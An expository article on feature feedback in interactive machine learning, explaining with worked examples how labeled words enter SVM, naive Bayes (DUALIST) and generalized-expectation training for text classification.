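# Labeled features and feature feedback in interactive machine learning

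## What it means to label a feature

Interactive machine learning trains a model through repeated exchanges with a person. In most of these exchanges, the person names the class that one example, or *instance*, belongs to. The person can instead give *feature feedback*, which is any statement about which features matter. A *feature* is a measurable property of an instance, such as the presence of a word in a document, and a *labeled feature* is one that a person has tied to one or more classes. Much of the research concerns text classification, the sorting of documents into categories, partly because its features are words, which people already understand.

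A common test task is to sort messages from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, into those about baseball and those about hockey. A person can label one message "hockey", which gives the learner the class of that message and whatever it can infer from it about the rest. The person can also state that the word "puck" indicates hockey. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) uses this example to introduce the term "labeled feature". The statement describes only a tendency, since a baseball fan may mention a puck in passing, but it bears on every message that contains "puck", including unread ones. The person can make it before seeing any messages, and people judge a word several times faster than they judge a document.

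### Why a few labeled documents leave so much open

In the early work, software reduces each document to a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, before classifying it. The classifier therefore has no access to the word order or meaning of a message. With a vocabulary of "puck", "inning", "goal" and "the", a message might become (2, 0, 1, 9). Real vocabularies are far larger. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, counted adjacent pairs and triples of words as well as single words, which gave 33,378 features for picking out company earnings reports from Reuters news stories.

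A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, multiplies each count by its weight and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

Here x₁ to x_N are the counts, w₁ to w_N the weights, and b a constant that shifts the threshold. A message with a positive score is classified as hockey, and one with a negative score as baseball. If "puck" has weight +2, "inning" −2, "goal" +0.5 and "the" 0, and b is 0, the message above scores 4.5 and is classified as hockey. Godbole, Harpale and colleagues (2004) point out in *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels* that the weights are easy to interpret because counts are never negative. The sign of a weight shows which class the word favors, and its size shows how much each occurrence changes the score.

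Training means finding the weights, but a few labeled documents barely constrain them. Two documents impose two conditions on 33,378 unknown weights, and infinitely many sets of weights satisfy both, so the learner needs a rule for picking one. A support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that both groups used, picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the labeled documents of the two classes. This rule is sensible, but it contains no information about hockey. Raghavan and colleagues give a toy example with two words and two documents. The first document contains one word once and the other twice, and the second has the counts reversed. The SVM gives the two words weights of equal size and opposite sign, and it would do the same if the words were "puck" and "yesterday". With little evidence to prefer one feature over another, the learner has to spread its weight roughly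 evenly over many of them.

Godbole and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a classifier for Reuters stories about interest rates, first with one labeled document per class and then with fifty. With one per class, the words with the largest positive weights included "forecast", "bank", "noon" and "account". With fifty, the top words were "rate", "fe" (for foreign exchange) and "pct" (for percent), with "interest" a little further down. "Noon" presumably ranked high because it happened to be in the one interest-rate story the learner had seen. Any newspaper reader could have suggested "rate" and "interest" before training, but an abbreviation like "fe" would have been harder to think of.

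One remedy is *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which documents the annotator labels. The most common form is *uncertainty sampling*, where the learner asks about the instance the current model is least sure of. Raghavan and colleagues began with one random document from each class and trained an SVM on the pair. At each step they drew 500 unlabeled documents at random, asked for the label of the one closest to the boundary between the classes, and retrained. The label of a document near the boundary could change the model, while the label of one far from it would probably only confirm what the model already predicts. At the start, however, the boundary itself depends on weights like the one for "noon". Each answer is also still a single class for a whole document, and doesn't indicate which of its several hundred words was responsible.

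### What the person asserts, and what stays unsaid

Feature feedback comes in several forms that are easy to confuse. They differ in how much the person specifies, and the learner has to fill in the rest with assumptions.

To label a feature is to name the class it suggests, such as hockey for the word "puck". Druck and colleagues allow a word to have more than one class, and they expect annotators to discard a word like "the", which has no strong tie to any class. The label doesn't record how strongly a word indicates its class. Perhaps 99 of 100 messages with "puck" are about hockey, and only 70 of 100 with "goal", but both words get the same label. Druck and colleagues chose not to ask for these proportions because they doubted that people could estimate them accurately, and suggested coarse grades such as "strongly indicative" as a possible alternative. A result from Liu, Li and colleagues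 (2004) gives some support for that caution. In *Text Classification by Labeling Words*, they also let users assign a word to several classes, and found that giving each class its own weight was not effective.

The label also applies to the word wherever it occurs, regardless of the words next to it. Godbole and colleagues found "Union" among the heavily weighted words for stories about crude oil, where it came from "Pacific Union", while in other categories it came from "Soviet Union". "Bank" raises the same problem because it also occurs in "blood bank". A labeled word doesn't determine how to classify documents that lack it. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of a rule that predicts spam if "buy now" occurs. The rule beats random guessing, but it gives no prediction for a message without the phrase.

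Annotators who mark a feature as relevant do not specify which class it favors. Raghavan and colleagues showed people one word at a time and asked whether it helped to separate baseball messages from hockey messages. People were told to answer "relevant" whichever class the word favored, so "puck" and "inning" would both be marked relevant, while "banana" would not. This simplifies the annotator's job, but relevance marks alone cannot classify a message, because labeled documents are needed to determine which class each word favors. The other button read "not relevant/don't know", so pressing it could mean either that the annotator judged the word unhelpful or that they did not know.

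A feature's relevance also depends on which classes are being compared. Raghavan and colleagues describe news stories about two hurricanes, Mitch and George. "Storm" appears in 50% of the Mitch stories and 75% of the George stories, so it is useful for finding hurricane news but poor for telling the two storms apart. "Mitch" is better for telling them apart because it appears in 42% of the Mitch stories and in none of the others.

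Even with the classes fixed, "relevant" can mean two things. *Learning from Labeled Features for Document Filtering* (Zhang, Zhang and Xing, 2014) studies systems that pick documents from a stream for one reader. In the paper, a feature is *sufficient* to the extent that documents with the feature are relevant, P(relevant | feature), and *necessary* to the extent that relevant documents have the feature, P(feature | relevant). For a researcher on HIV, the medical subject heading "AIDS" is close to sufficient. For someone who reads news only in Spanish, "Language: Spanish" is necessary, but most Spanish articles will not interest that reader. A system that treated this feature as sufficient would deliver every Spanish article it received. However, the study found no significant difference in filtering performance between an interface that asked users about sufficiency and necessity separately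 and one that asked only about relevance.

A highlight is tied to one document. The annotator labels a message "hockey" and marks a *rationale*, the passage that justifies the label. The label shows which class the passage supports, and the passage gives context that an isolated word lacks. It is unclear how far the reason applies beyond that message. For example, if the passage is "he dropped his glove on the ice", it would be a mistake in this task to count "glove" toward hockey. Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the annotator may stop looking after finding one good reason.

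Finally, a person can name a *discriminative feature*, one that is true of one instance but not of another with a different label. Say the learner has put a new message in the baseball class because it resembles an earlier baseball message. The person corrects the label to hockey and points out that the new message mentions a puck and the old one does not. This kind of claim may be the easiest to get right, since it concerns only two messages and requires no view of the whole collection, but it doesn't establish whether "puck" would separate any other pair, or how many hockey messages contain the word.

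### Where the idea came from

People gave feedback on words to search engines well before they gave it to classifiers. In the standard technique, relevance feedback, a user marks some retrieved documents as relevant and the system adds words from those documents to the query. Croft and Das (1990), in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems*, called this "a very crude way" of finding out what in a document interests the user. They had 20 people, mostly computing or engineering students, write a query for a collection of computer science abstracts. The participants underlined the important words, rated their importance and listed related words. After a first search, they also marked the interesting words in the documents they had judged relevant.

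Croft and Das measured precision, the share of the ten top-ranked documents that were relevant. The related words and importance ratings raised it by 30% on the first search, to 0.48. For the second search, they extended the same enriched query in two ways. Adding every word from the relevant documents gave a precision of 0.23, and adding only the words that users had marked gave 0.38. The difference is large, but it rests on 20 queries and conflicts with Salton and Buckley's earlier finding that adding all the words was very effective. Two smaller observations also apply to classifiers. Participants mostly used the top two levels of the importance scale, which suggests that people distinguish only a few degrees of importance. Only 35% of the extra words they supplied appeared in the relevant documents that the system used for feedback, so people knew useful words that a handful of labeled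 documents would not have revealed.

In early work on classification, people mostly wrote down such knowledge before training started. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into Boosting* (Schapire, Rochery and colleagues, 2002) combined hand-written rules with labeled data in boosting, which builds an accurate classifier from many rough rules of thumb. A later article on the approach, *Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005), reports that prior knowledge could substantially improve performance on four datasets. Wu and Srihari (2004) took a similar approach with SVMs, using labeled words to give unlabeled documents a provisional class and a confidence score, according to Druck and colleagues.

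Liu and colleagues dropped the labeled documents altogether and asked users only to choose representative words for each class. People find it hard to think of enough words unaided, so the system grouped the unlabeled documents into clusters, ranked the words that best told the clusters apart, and let users pick from the list. Recognizing a good word is easier than recalling one, and later systems have generally shown people candidates too.

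At about the same time, researchers began asking people for knowledge during training instead of having them write it in advance. Godbole and colleagues built HIClass, a system that could ask users to assign classes to single words as well as documents. But their experiment on word labels took the labels from a classifier trained on all the data, so it did not test whether people could supply them. In *InterActive Feature Selection* (2005), Raghavan, Madani and Jones argued that active learning should work on documents and words together. After each document, their learner presents a short list of words, and the user marks the relevant ones. They also measured real people's answers, and assumed that those people knew the topic rather than machine learning.

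### Annotators and feature oracles

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so much of the evidence comes from programs that stand in for them. An *annotator* is a real person, who can make mistakes, whereas a *feature oracle* is a program that uses the true labels of the whole data set to compute which features are relevant. Experiments use the oracle to estimate how much feature feedback could help if the answers were nearly perfect. It has no practical use outside experiments, because anyone who had all the labels wouldn't need feedback.

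The oracle of Raghavan and colleagues ranks features by *information gain*, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is present tells one about the class:

IG = Σ P(c, τ) log [ P(c, τ) / (P(c) P(τ)) ]

The sum runs over both classes c and over τ = 1 (the feature is present) and τ = 0 (it is absent). If the word is equally common in both classes, every logarithm is zero and so is the gain. Suppose half the messages are about hockey and half about baseball, and "puck" occurs in 30% of the hockey messages and none of the baseball messages. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is about 0.17 bits out of a possible 1. It is this low because "puck", although it occurs only in hockey messages, is missing from most of them. A word that occurred in 30% of baseball messages and no hockey messages would score the same, so information gain, like a relevance mark, does not show which class a word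 indicates. The oracle of Druck and colleagues therefore labels the word with the class it occurs with most often, and with any other class it occurs with at least half as often.

An oracle and an annotator can agree on the class of every document and still disagree about which words are relevant. In the Reuters earnings task, "ct", short for "cents", is a highly predictive feature, and the oracle ranks it highly based on word counts. One participant in the study by Raghavan and colleagues did not know the abbreviation and chose "not relevant/don't know". She worked out what it meant only after she had answered, when she went on to read the documents.

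Her mistake came partly from the order of the questions. The researchers had people judge all the words before judging any documents, so that reading the documents could not help them judge the words. For practical use they preferred to mix the two tasks, because someone who sees "ct" in a few earnings reports may then recognize it as relevant. So they expected these judgments to be worse than those of someone who labels both together.

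## Turning labeled words into weights and priors

Marking a word such as "puck" affects the classifier only if the training procedure uses the mark. The most direct methods keep the form of the classifier and change the starting conditions for training. Some make it easier for a relevant word to get a large weight. Others add a *prior*, an assumption about how common a word is in each class, made before the classifier counts any documents.

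### Scaling the relevant features

When a user marks a word as relevant, Raghavan and colleagues' learner multiplies that word's count by 10 in every document, labeled or unlabeled, and leaves the other counts unchanged. It then trains the SVM as usual.

Their toy example with two words and two documents shows how this affects the weights. The first document is (1, 2) with label +1, and the second (2, 1) with label −1. The widest gap comes from the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give the first document a score of at least 1 and the second a score of at most −1. These weights are w = (−1, 1), with b = 0.

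Now suppose the user marks the first word as relevant. The documents become (10, 2) and (20, 1). With one document per class, the weights are always proportional to the difference between the two documents, which is now (−10, 1), and the two scores must differ by 2. That gives w ≈ (−0.198, 0.020). But each occurrence of the first word now counts ten times, so the weights per actual occurrence are −1.98 and 0.02. The first word matters 100 times as much as the second, because the factor of 10 enters twice, once when the SVM sets the weights and once when it applies them. (Raghavan and colleagues print the new weights as (0.043, −0.0043). The signs must be a slip, since the first word is more frequent in the document labeled −1.)

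The researchers chose the factor of 10 after a quick test on three topics. In experiments where an oracle chose the words, they removed the unmarked words, which is equivalent to multiplying them by 0. When people chose the words, the researchers kept the unmarked ones so that an annotator who didn't recognize "ct" couldn't delete it by leaving it unmarked.

Scaling needs only a relevance mark, which can help when a user doesn't know which class a word indicates. In Raghavan (2007), *Tandem Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops the approach further, one user sorting baseball from hockey remembered that "Devils" was a team name but not which sport the team played. The user could still mark the word as relevant and let the labeled documents determine which sport it indicated. But the labeled documents have to contain the word. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its labeled documents,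 so a word that occurs in none of them has weight zero, and scaling cannot change that. Marking "puck", for example, has no effect until a labeled message contains it.

### Scaling as a weaker penalty

Training a linear classifier usually means minimizing a sum of two terms:

average loss on the labeled documents + λ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The loss measures how badly the weights fit the labels. The second term, the *regularization* penalty, discourages large weights, so that a coincidence in a few documents doesn't make the classifier rely heavily on a word. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, reduce the penalty for relevant words only. They replace each w_j² with A_j w_j², where A_j is 1 for an ordinary word and smaller for a relevant one (1/20 in their experiments). Annotators highlight words while they label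 documents, but the algorithm uses a highlight only to mark the word as relevant and ignores the class of the document it came from.

In the toy example, the weights (−1, 1) and (−1.98, 0.02) both put the two documents exactly 2 apart, so they fit the labels equally well once b is set correctly. The ordinary penalty is 2 for the first pair and about 3.92 for the second, so training produces the first. If A₁ is 1/100, the penalties become 1.01 and 0.04, and training produces the second, the same weights that scaling by 10 produced.

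Poulis and Dasgupta prove in their Lemma 6 that this always happens for a linear SVM. Suppose we divide each count x_j by √A_j and multiply each weight w_j by √A_j. Their products stay the same, so the document scores and the loss don't change. The ordinary penalty on the new weights, the sum of (√A_j w_j)², equals the reduced penalty on the old ones, so minimizing one expression minimizes the other. A penalty of 1/100 is the same as scaling by 10, and a penalty of 1/20 is the same as scaling by √20, or about 4.5. Poulis and Dasgupta therefore trust the annotator less than Raghavan and colleagues did.

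Poulis and Dasgupta describe their approach as novel, although the lemma shows that it is equivalent to a method published eleven years earlier. (The equivalence is not exact for the version in Raghavan's thesis, which returns each document to a standard length after scaling.) The new form is still useful because it let Poulis and Dasgupta prove a bound on the classifier's error. It also suggests a way to phase out the feature feedback. The penalty on relevant words can return to 1 as labeled documents accumulate, because an ordinary SVM can eventually find the weights by itself.

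They also point out that if an annotator highlights "filibuster" in a story about politics, the lower penalty affects only that word, which few stories contain. The classifier learns nothing about "senate" or "amendment", so they also designed a model that applies the feedback to a whole topic, meaning a group of words that tend to occur together.

### Imaginary occurrences

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, built an annotation tool called DUALIST around a different classifier, naive Bayes. This classifier estimates how frequent each word is in each class. To classify a message, it starts with the odds of the two classes and multiplies them by one ratio for every word in the message:

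odds of hockey = P(hockey) / P(baseball) × product of P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball)

It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent once the class is known. The estimate of each word's frequency is

P(word | class) = (m + occurrences of the word in labeled documents of the class) / (the same sum over all words)

The number m is a *pseudo-count*, a count of imaginary occurrences. Usually m is 1 for every word, so that a word missing from the labeled documents doesn't get a probability of zero. In DUALIST, labeling a word with a class raises its m in that class to 1 + α. Settles set α to 50 after finding that accuracy changed little for values below 100.

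Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words, nobody has labeled a document, and "puck" is the only labeled word. Hockey then has 1,050 imaginary occurrences, of which 51 are "puck", and baseball has 1,000, of which one is "puck". Each "puck" in a message multiplies the odds of hockey by (51/1,050) / (1/1,000), or about 49.

The label also lowers the probability of every other word under hockey to 1/1,050, compared with 1/1,000 under baseball, so each one multiplies the odds of hockey by about 0.95. Roughly 80 such words cancel out one "puck". If the person also labels "inning" as baseball, the totals are equal again and this effect disappears. "Puck" then multiplies the odds of hockey by 51.

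Up to this point the label affects only messages that contain "puck". To extend its effect to other messages, DUALIST runs one step of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure that estimates the labels of unlabeled data and then learns from those estimates. DUALIST first builds a classifier from the pseudo-counts alone and uses it to give each unlabeled document a probability for each class. It then recounts the words in all the documents, giving each unlabeled document a tenth of the weight of a labeled one and dividing that weight between the classes according to their probabilities.

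For example, if "puck" and "inning" are labeled and the classes are equally common, a message with one "puck" and no "inning" has a 98% probability of being about hockey. If 100 such messages each contain "goalie" twice, the recount adds about 19.6 occurrences of "goalie" to hockey and 0.4 to baseball. If the totals for the two classes are still similar, "goalie" now favors hockey by about 15 to 1, although nobody has labeled it.

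Settles left the labeled documents out of the first guess because there are too few early on to give good results. Repeating the procedure until it converged took four to ten rounds and rarely improved accuracy, so DUALIST stops after one.

DUALIST's interface depends on this speed. The left side of the screen shows unlabeled documents, with a button for each class and an "X" for discarding documents that are too ambiguous. The right side has a column of candidate words for each class. A user who is thinking about baseball can go down one column and click "plate", "pitcher" and "bases" without choosing a class each time. Each column also has a box for typing in other words and a list of labeled words, where the user can undo labels. DUALIST could retrain after every click, but users were frustrated when words moved or vanished just as they were about to click them, so it waits until the user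 presses a submit button.

DUALIST ranks words by information gain to choose the candidates, using the labeled documents and its predictions for the rest. Each word goes in the column of the class it occurs with most often, and of any other class it occurs with at least 75% as often.

Poulis and Dasgupta compare their reduced penalty to Settles's larger prior, but the two are only partly alike. A reduced penalty allows a word's weight to be large in either direction, while Settles's pseudo-counts also set the direction, so they work before anyone has labeled a document.

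### Pooling multinomials and pseudo-documents

DUALIST adds imaginary occurrences to real ones. An earlier method, *pooling multinomials*, builds separate word frequencies from the labeled words and averages them with the frequencies from the labeled documents. It comes from Gryc, Melville and Lawrence (2009), *Sentiment analysis of blogs by combining lexical knowledge with text classification*, where the labeled words are lists of positive and negative terms. Melville and Sindhwani (2009), in *Active Dual Supervision*, applied it to movie reviews, where "thrilling" might be positive and "boring" negative, and gave the two sets of frequencies equal weight:

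P(word | class) = ½ P_documents(word | class) + ½ P_labels(word | class)

Suppose a person has labeled p positive and n negative words. In P_labels, each labeled word has probability 1/(p + n) in its own class and a hundredth of that in the other class. The unlabeled words share the remaining probability. With ten positive and ten negative labeled words in a vocabulary of 1,000, each labeled word has probability 0.05 in its own class and 0.0005 in the other, and each of the 980 unlabeled words has about 0.0005 in both.

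The formula is sensitive to uneven labeling. In P_labels, an unlabeled word's probability in the positive class is n/p times its probability in the negative class. If someone labels 15 positive words and 5 negative ones, every unlabeled word becomes three times as likely in the negative class. In DUALIST, the same labels would make it 1.4 times as likely before the EM step. These ratios work against the class with more labeled words, but other factors also affect the result. In Settles's user study, one person labeled mostly words for a single class, and the classifier came to favor that class.

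A labeled word can also enter training as a document. Godbole and colleagues turn "puck" into a *pseudo-document* that contains only that word, label it hockey, and add it to the SVM's training set. Its score is the weight of "puck" plus the bias b, and training penalizes a score below 1. If the score is already at least 1, the label will probably change nothing, so their system requests labels only for words whose scores lie between −1 and 1. It also estimates how much each possible label would reduce uncertainty about the unlabeled documents. This requires no retraining because the system treats a pseudo-document as changing only the weight of its own word.

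They found only small gains, which they attributed to the small amount of text in a set of labeled words. The way they represent documents probably contributes too. They scale every document vector to Euclidean length 1, so in a message of 100 different words, each occurring once, each word has the value 0.1. A weight of 1 on "puck" then adds only 0.1 to the message's score.

Raghavan tested scaling and pseudo-documents alongside a third method, which gives unlabeled documents provisional labels according to the labeled words they contain. Each method was used to classify Reuters stories after 12 documents had been labeled and a feature oracle had answered up to 100 questions about words. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds) on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.420 without word feedback, 0.433 with pseudo-documents,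 0.553 with scaling, 0.592 with provisional labels, and 0.651 with all three methods. Pseudo-documents added very little to the combination, since scaling and provisional labels reached 0.638 without them, even though Raghavan had tuned the settings for all three together on some of the Reuters topics.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods require different information from the person, which affects the tasks they suit.

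| Method | What the person gives | More than two classes | A word with two classes | Effect on unlabeled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling or a weaker penalty | Relevance mark | Yes | No conflict, since the mark names no class | Their weights tend to shrink |
| Pseudo-counts (DUALIST) | Class label | Yes | Yes | Learns about them through the EM step |
| Pooling multinomials | Class label | No | No | None intended, but uneven labeling shifts them |
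| Pseudo-documents | Class label | Yes, with one classifier per class | Yes, with one classifier per class | Very little |

Giving a word two classes is useful only when there are other classes to rule out. In a task with just baseball and hockey, labeling "score" as both gives it the same pseudo-count in each class, so the word favors neither. If the collection also includes messages about politics, the same two labels help to separate sports from the rest. The difference in the last column comes more from the use of unlabeled documents than from how each method represents a label. Settles added the same EM step to pooling multinomials, and Raghavan's provisional labels serve a similar purpose for SVMs.

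Naive Bayes is fast because training it is mostly counting. On a single 2.53 GHz processor, Settles's version with the EM step trained in 0.3 seconds or less on seven of eight test collections and in 6.9 seconds on the eighth, the full set of 20 newsgroups. Scaling adds only a multiplication to ordinary SVM training and works with existing software, but it requires solving the SVM's optimization problem again after each round of feedback.

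The methods also differ in how easily documents can correct a mislabeled word. Suppose someone labels "puck" as baseball, when it makes up 0.5% of the words in hockey messages and 0.01% in baseball messages. In DUALIST, the 50 imaginary occurrences stay fixed while real ones accumulate, so about 10,000 words of labeled text from each class would cancel the error. Unlabeled messages may slow the correction, because the first guess at their classes relies entirely on the word labels and would tend to put messages with "puck" in the baseball class.

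With pooling, the error may persist no matter how many documents people label. If the person has labeled 20 words in all and the two sets of frequencies keep equal weight, "puck" will still favor baseball by about 9 to 1. Gryc and colleagues looked for ways to set the weight automatically, which might reduce the problem.

A pseudo-document with the wrong label pushes the weight of "puck" in the wrong direction, but an SVM can misclassify some training examples in return for a penalty. Raghavan divides that penalty by the number of labeled words, which makes it easier for real documents to outweigh any one pseudo-document.

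Scaling can exaggerate a coincidence like the one that gave "noon" a high weight for interest rates. If a user marks such a word as relevant, the word will have even more influence on the SVM. But marking a word as relevant doesn't assign it to a class, so scaling cannot record the wrong one, and further stories can reduce the word's weight or reverse its direction.

Labeled words can also reduce accuracy when they are weak clues. Settles had an oracle label 100 words in the Reuters collection, which had to include poor clues such as "south" for company acquisitions, and accuracy was lower than with ten words. DUALIST gives "south" the same 50 imaginary occurrences as a much better clue. Its formula allows a different number for each word, so "inning" could count for more than "score" as a sign of baseball, but Settles left that for later work.

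## Generalized expectation criteria

When a user labels "puck" as hockey, DUALIST adds 50 imaginary occurrences of the word, a number that means little to the user. Most people would find it easier to estimate that about nine in ten messages with "puck" are about hockey. A *generalized expectation (GE) criterion* lets the learner train on such an estimate. The learner compares the estimate with its average prediction on unlabeled messages containing "puck" and adjusts its weights to bring the two closer.

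*Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007) describes a developer who sees a model repeat the same egregious error and wants to adjust one weight by hand. Because the weights balance one another, this could cause new errors elsewhere. If the developer instead states an expectation and retrains the model, the other weights can adjust. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model to labeled data, is a special case of GE in which the expectations come from the labels, and the paper does not present GE as a fundamentally new statistical estimator. In GE, the expectations can also come from a person's general knowledge, and they need to cover only the features that the person knows something about.

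### The training objective

The general form is

G(θ) = S( E_U [ E_θ [ f(x, y) ] ] )

Here x is an instance, y is a class, and θ is the model's weights. The function f(x, y) defines the quantity whose expectation is taken. E_θ averages f over the classes, weighted by the model's probabilities for x, and E_U averages the result over the unlabeled instances U. S scores this average, and training looks for the weights that give the highest score.

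The simplest f records only the class. The average is then the model's expected share of messages about hockey, and S scores how close this is to a known share, such as one half. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, call this *label regularization*.

For labeled features, Druck and colleagues restrict the average to the messages that contain the feature. If C_k unlabeled messages contain feature k, the model's average prediction for them is

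p̃(y | k) = (1 / C_k) × sum of p(y | x) over the messages x that contain k

Suppose three messages contain "puck", and the model gives them hockey probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Then p̃(hockey | puck) is 0.6. The probabilities for single messages come from logistic regression:

p(y | x) = exp( Σ_j θ_yj x_j ) / Z(x)

In this formula, x_j is the count of word j, θ_yj is the weight of word j for class y, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all classes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

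The target is the *reference distribution* p̂(y | k), the class proportions expected among messages that contain the feature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's average is from it:

D_k = Σ_y p̂(y | k) log [ p̂(y | k) / p̃(y | k) ]

If the reference distribution for "puck" is 0.9 hockey and 0.1 baseball, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 on average has a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. A model that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.037, and one that matches the target exactly has a divergence of zero. Overshooting the target also increases the divergence. Average predictions of 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.367, which is worse than the result for 0.6 and 0.4.

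The full objective, which training maximizes, has one such term for each feature in the set K of labeled features, plus a penalty on large weights:

O = − Σ_{k in K} D_k − Σ θ² / (2σ²)

The second sum, over all the weights, is the regularization penalty from earlier in different notation. Statisticians call it a Gaussian prior because it corresponds to assuming that the weights follow a bell curve around zero with variance σ². Druck and colleagues set σ to 1. The objective uses no labeled documents, but one can add a likelihood term for them.

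The target applies to the average over messages, not to each message. Ten messages with "puck" satisfy it if the model gives each a 90% chance of being about hockey, or if it is certain that nine are about hockey and one is about baseball. The model can therefore still classify a message with "puck" as baseball if its other words point to baseball. But the divergence does not favor the second solution, which is more useful. Mann and McCallum found that label regularization occasionally gave every instance the same probabilities, so the classifier put everything in the largest class. To prevent this in tasks with more than two classes, they multiplied all the scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities, which moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1.

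### How "goal" gets a weight

The gradient of the objective, which gives the direction in which training moves each weight, explains how a label on "puck" affects messages without the word. With two classes, only the difference between a word's hockey weight and its baseball weight matters. Call this difference w_j for word j. Let p be the model's hockey probability for one message, q the average of p over the messages with "puck", and r the target, 0.9. The divergence changes with q at the rate (q − r) / (q(1 − q)), and p changes with w_j at the rate p(1 − p)x_j. Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the push on w_j:

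push on w_j = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)) × average of p(1 − p)x_j over messages with "puck"

The first factor is the same for every word, and it shrinks to zero as the average prediction approaches the target. Inside the average, p(1 − p) is largest for messages whose predictions are least certain, and x_j is the count of word j. So training adjusts the weight of any word that occurs in messages with "puck", whether or not anyone has labeled the word.

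Training starts with all the weights at zero, so every message has a hockey probability of 0.5. The push on each word is then 0.4 times its average count in messages with "puck". If "puck" occurs once in each of these messages and "goal" occurs once in half of them, the pushes are 0.4 and 0.2. The resulting positive weight on "goal" raises the hockey probability of messages that contain "goal" but not "puck".

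The prior spreads weight across words that occur together. If every message with "puck" also contains "goal" once, the two weights must add up to ln 9, or about 2.2, to give a probability of 0.9. Putting all the weight on "puck" gives a squared weight of 4.83. Splitting it equally gives squares that add up to 2.41, which the prior penalizes less.

With σ = 1, the prior is strong enough to make this sharing necessary. If "puck" were the only word in its messages, the optimal hockey probability would be 0.63, because a larger weight would increase the prior's penalty more than it improved the rest of the objective. If the messages all contained the same 20 words once each, the optimum would rise to 0.86. Druck and colleagues tested a version that gave no weight to unlabeled words, and F1 on the 20 newsgroups fell from 0.704 to 0.643.

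The same formula also gives weight to words that occur with "puck". If "the" occurs nine times in the average message, its first push toward hockey is 3.6, nine times that of "puck". A label on "inning" can cancel this push, because baseball messages contain "the" about as often and push it toward baseball. The push is not cancelled for a word that appears in only one class. If one hockey fan writes many of the messages with "puck" and signs them all "Go Leafs, Dave", "Dave" becomes evidence of hockey. That may improve accuracy on this collection, but it would be useless on messages from elsewhere.

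### Where the 0.9 comes from

Druck and colleagues have the program set the proportions rather than ask annotators for them. It mostly uses a rule of thumb from the boosting work of Schapire and colleagues. The classes the annotator named split 90% of the probability equally, and the other classes split the remaining 10%. With all 20 newsgroups as classes, "puck" gets 0.9 for hockey and about 0.005 for each of the other 19. "Score", labeled as both baseball and hockey, gets 0.45 for each.

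As in DUALIST, a weak clue counts as much as a strong one. If someone labels "season" as hockey, but only 60% of the messages containing it are about hockey, the GE term still pushes the average prediction for those messages toward 90%. Without labeled documents, only the prior and the other labeled words can counteract this.

The alternative is to set the reference distributions by voting. Each labeled word in a message counts as a vote for its class, and the votes determine provisional class proportions for the message. The reference distribution for "puck" is the average of these proportions over the messages that contain it. For instance, suppose "puck" appears in three messages. The first has no other labeled word, the second also has "goalie", and the third also has "inning". Their hockey proportions are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the target for "puck" is 0.83. Voting can give weak words lower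 targets without more work from the annotator, but only if those words often occur alongside words labeled for other classes. Druck and colleagues concluded that GE does not seem to need precise reference distributions to perform well.

### Labeling sequences

Some tasks require a label for every word. In an advertisement for an apartment, for example, a program might mark which words give the rent, the size or the contact details. Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields*, extended GE to such tasks. A *conditional random field* (CRF) is a relative of logistic regression that scores a whole sequence of labels at once:

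p(y | x) = exp( Σ_j θ_j F_j(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Now x is the full text of an ad, y is the sequence of labels for its words, and F_j(x, y) counts how often feature j occurs in the pair. One feature might occur each time "call" has the label *contact*, and another each time one *contact* word directly follows another.

Someone who labels "call" as *contact* is saying something about its occurrences throughout the ads. Let g(x, y) count the occurrences of "call" labeled *contact*, scaled so that its expected value E[g] is the predicted share of all occurrences, and let ĝ be the target share. Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, show that the gradient then has a simple form:

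push on θ_j = (ĝ / E[g]) × average over ads of ( E_θ[F_j g] − E_θ[F_j] E_θ[g] )

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of F_j and g under the model. It is positive if labelings of an ad in which "call" is *contact* also tend to have a high F_j. If the model already tends to give neighboring words the same label, the phone number after "call" is usually *contact* too in those labelings, so phone numbers gain weight for that label. The model can also learn in this way which labels tend to follow which, although no one has given it any information about their order. The push on "goal" is the same covariance when each instance has only one label.

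Covariances take a long time to compute for sequences. For an ad with n words and s possible labels, ordinary CRF training needs the probabilities of pairs of labels on neighboring words, which take time proportional to ns². The covariance adds a third label, the one on "call", which could be anywhere in the ad. Mann and McCallum's procedure takes time proportional to ns³. Druck, Settles and McCallum noticed that any label with a target of zero drops out of the gradient, so the program can skip it. If only m labels have nonzero targets, the time is proportional to nms². With 11 labels and one nonzero target per word, this takes one eleventh of the time. Retraining still took an average of four to six minutes in their user study, which is a long time to wait between rounds of questions.

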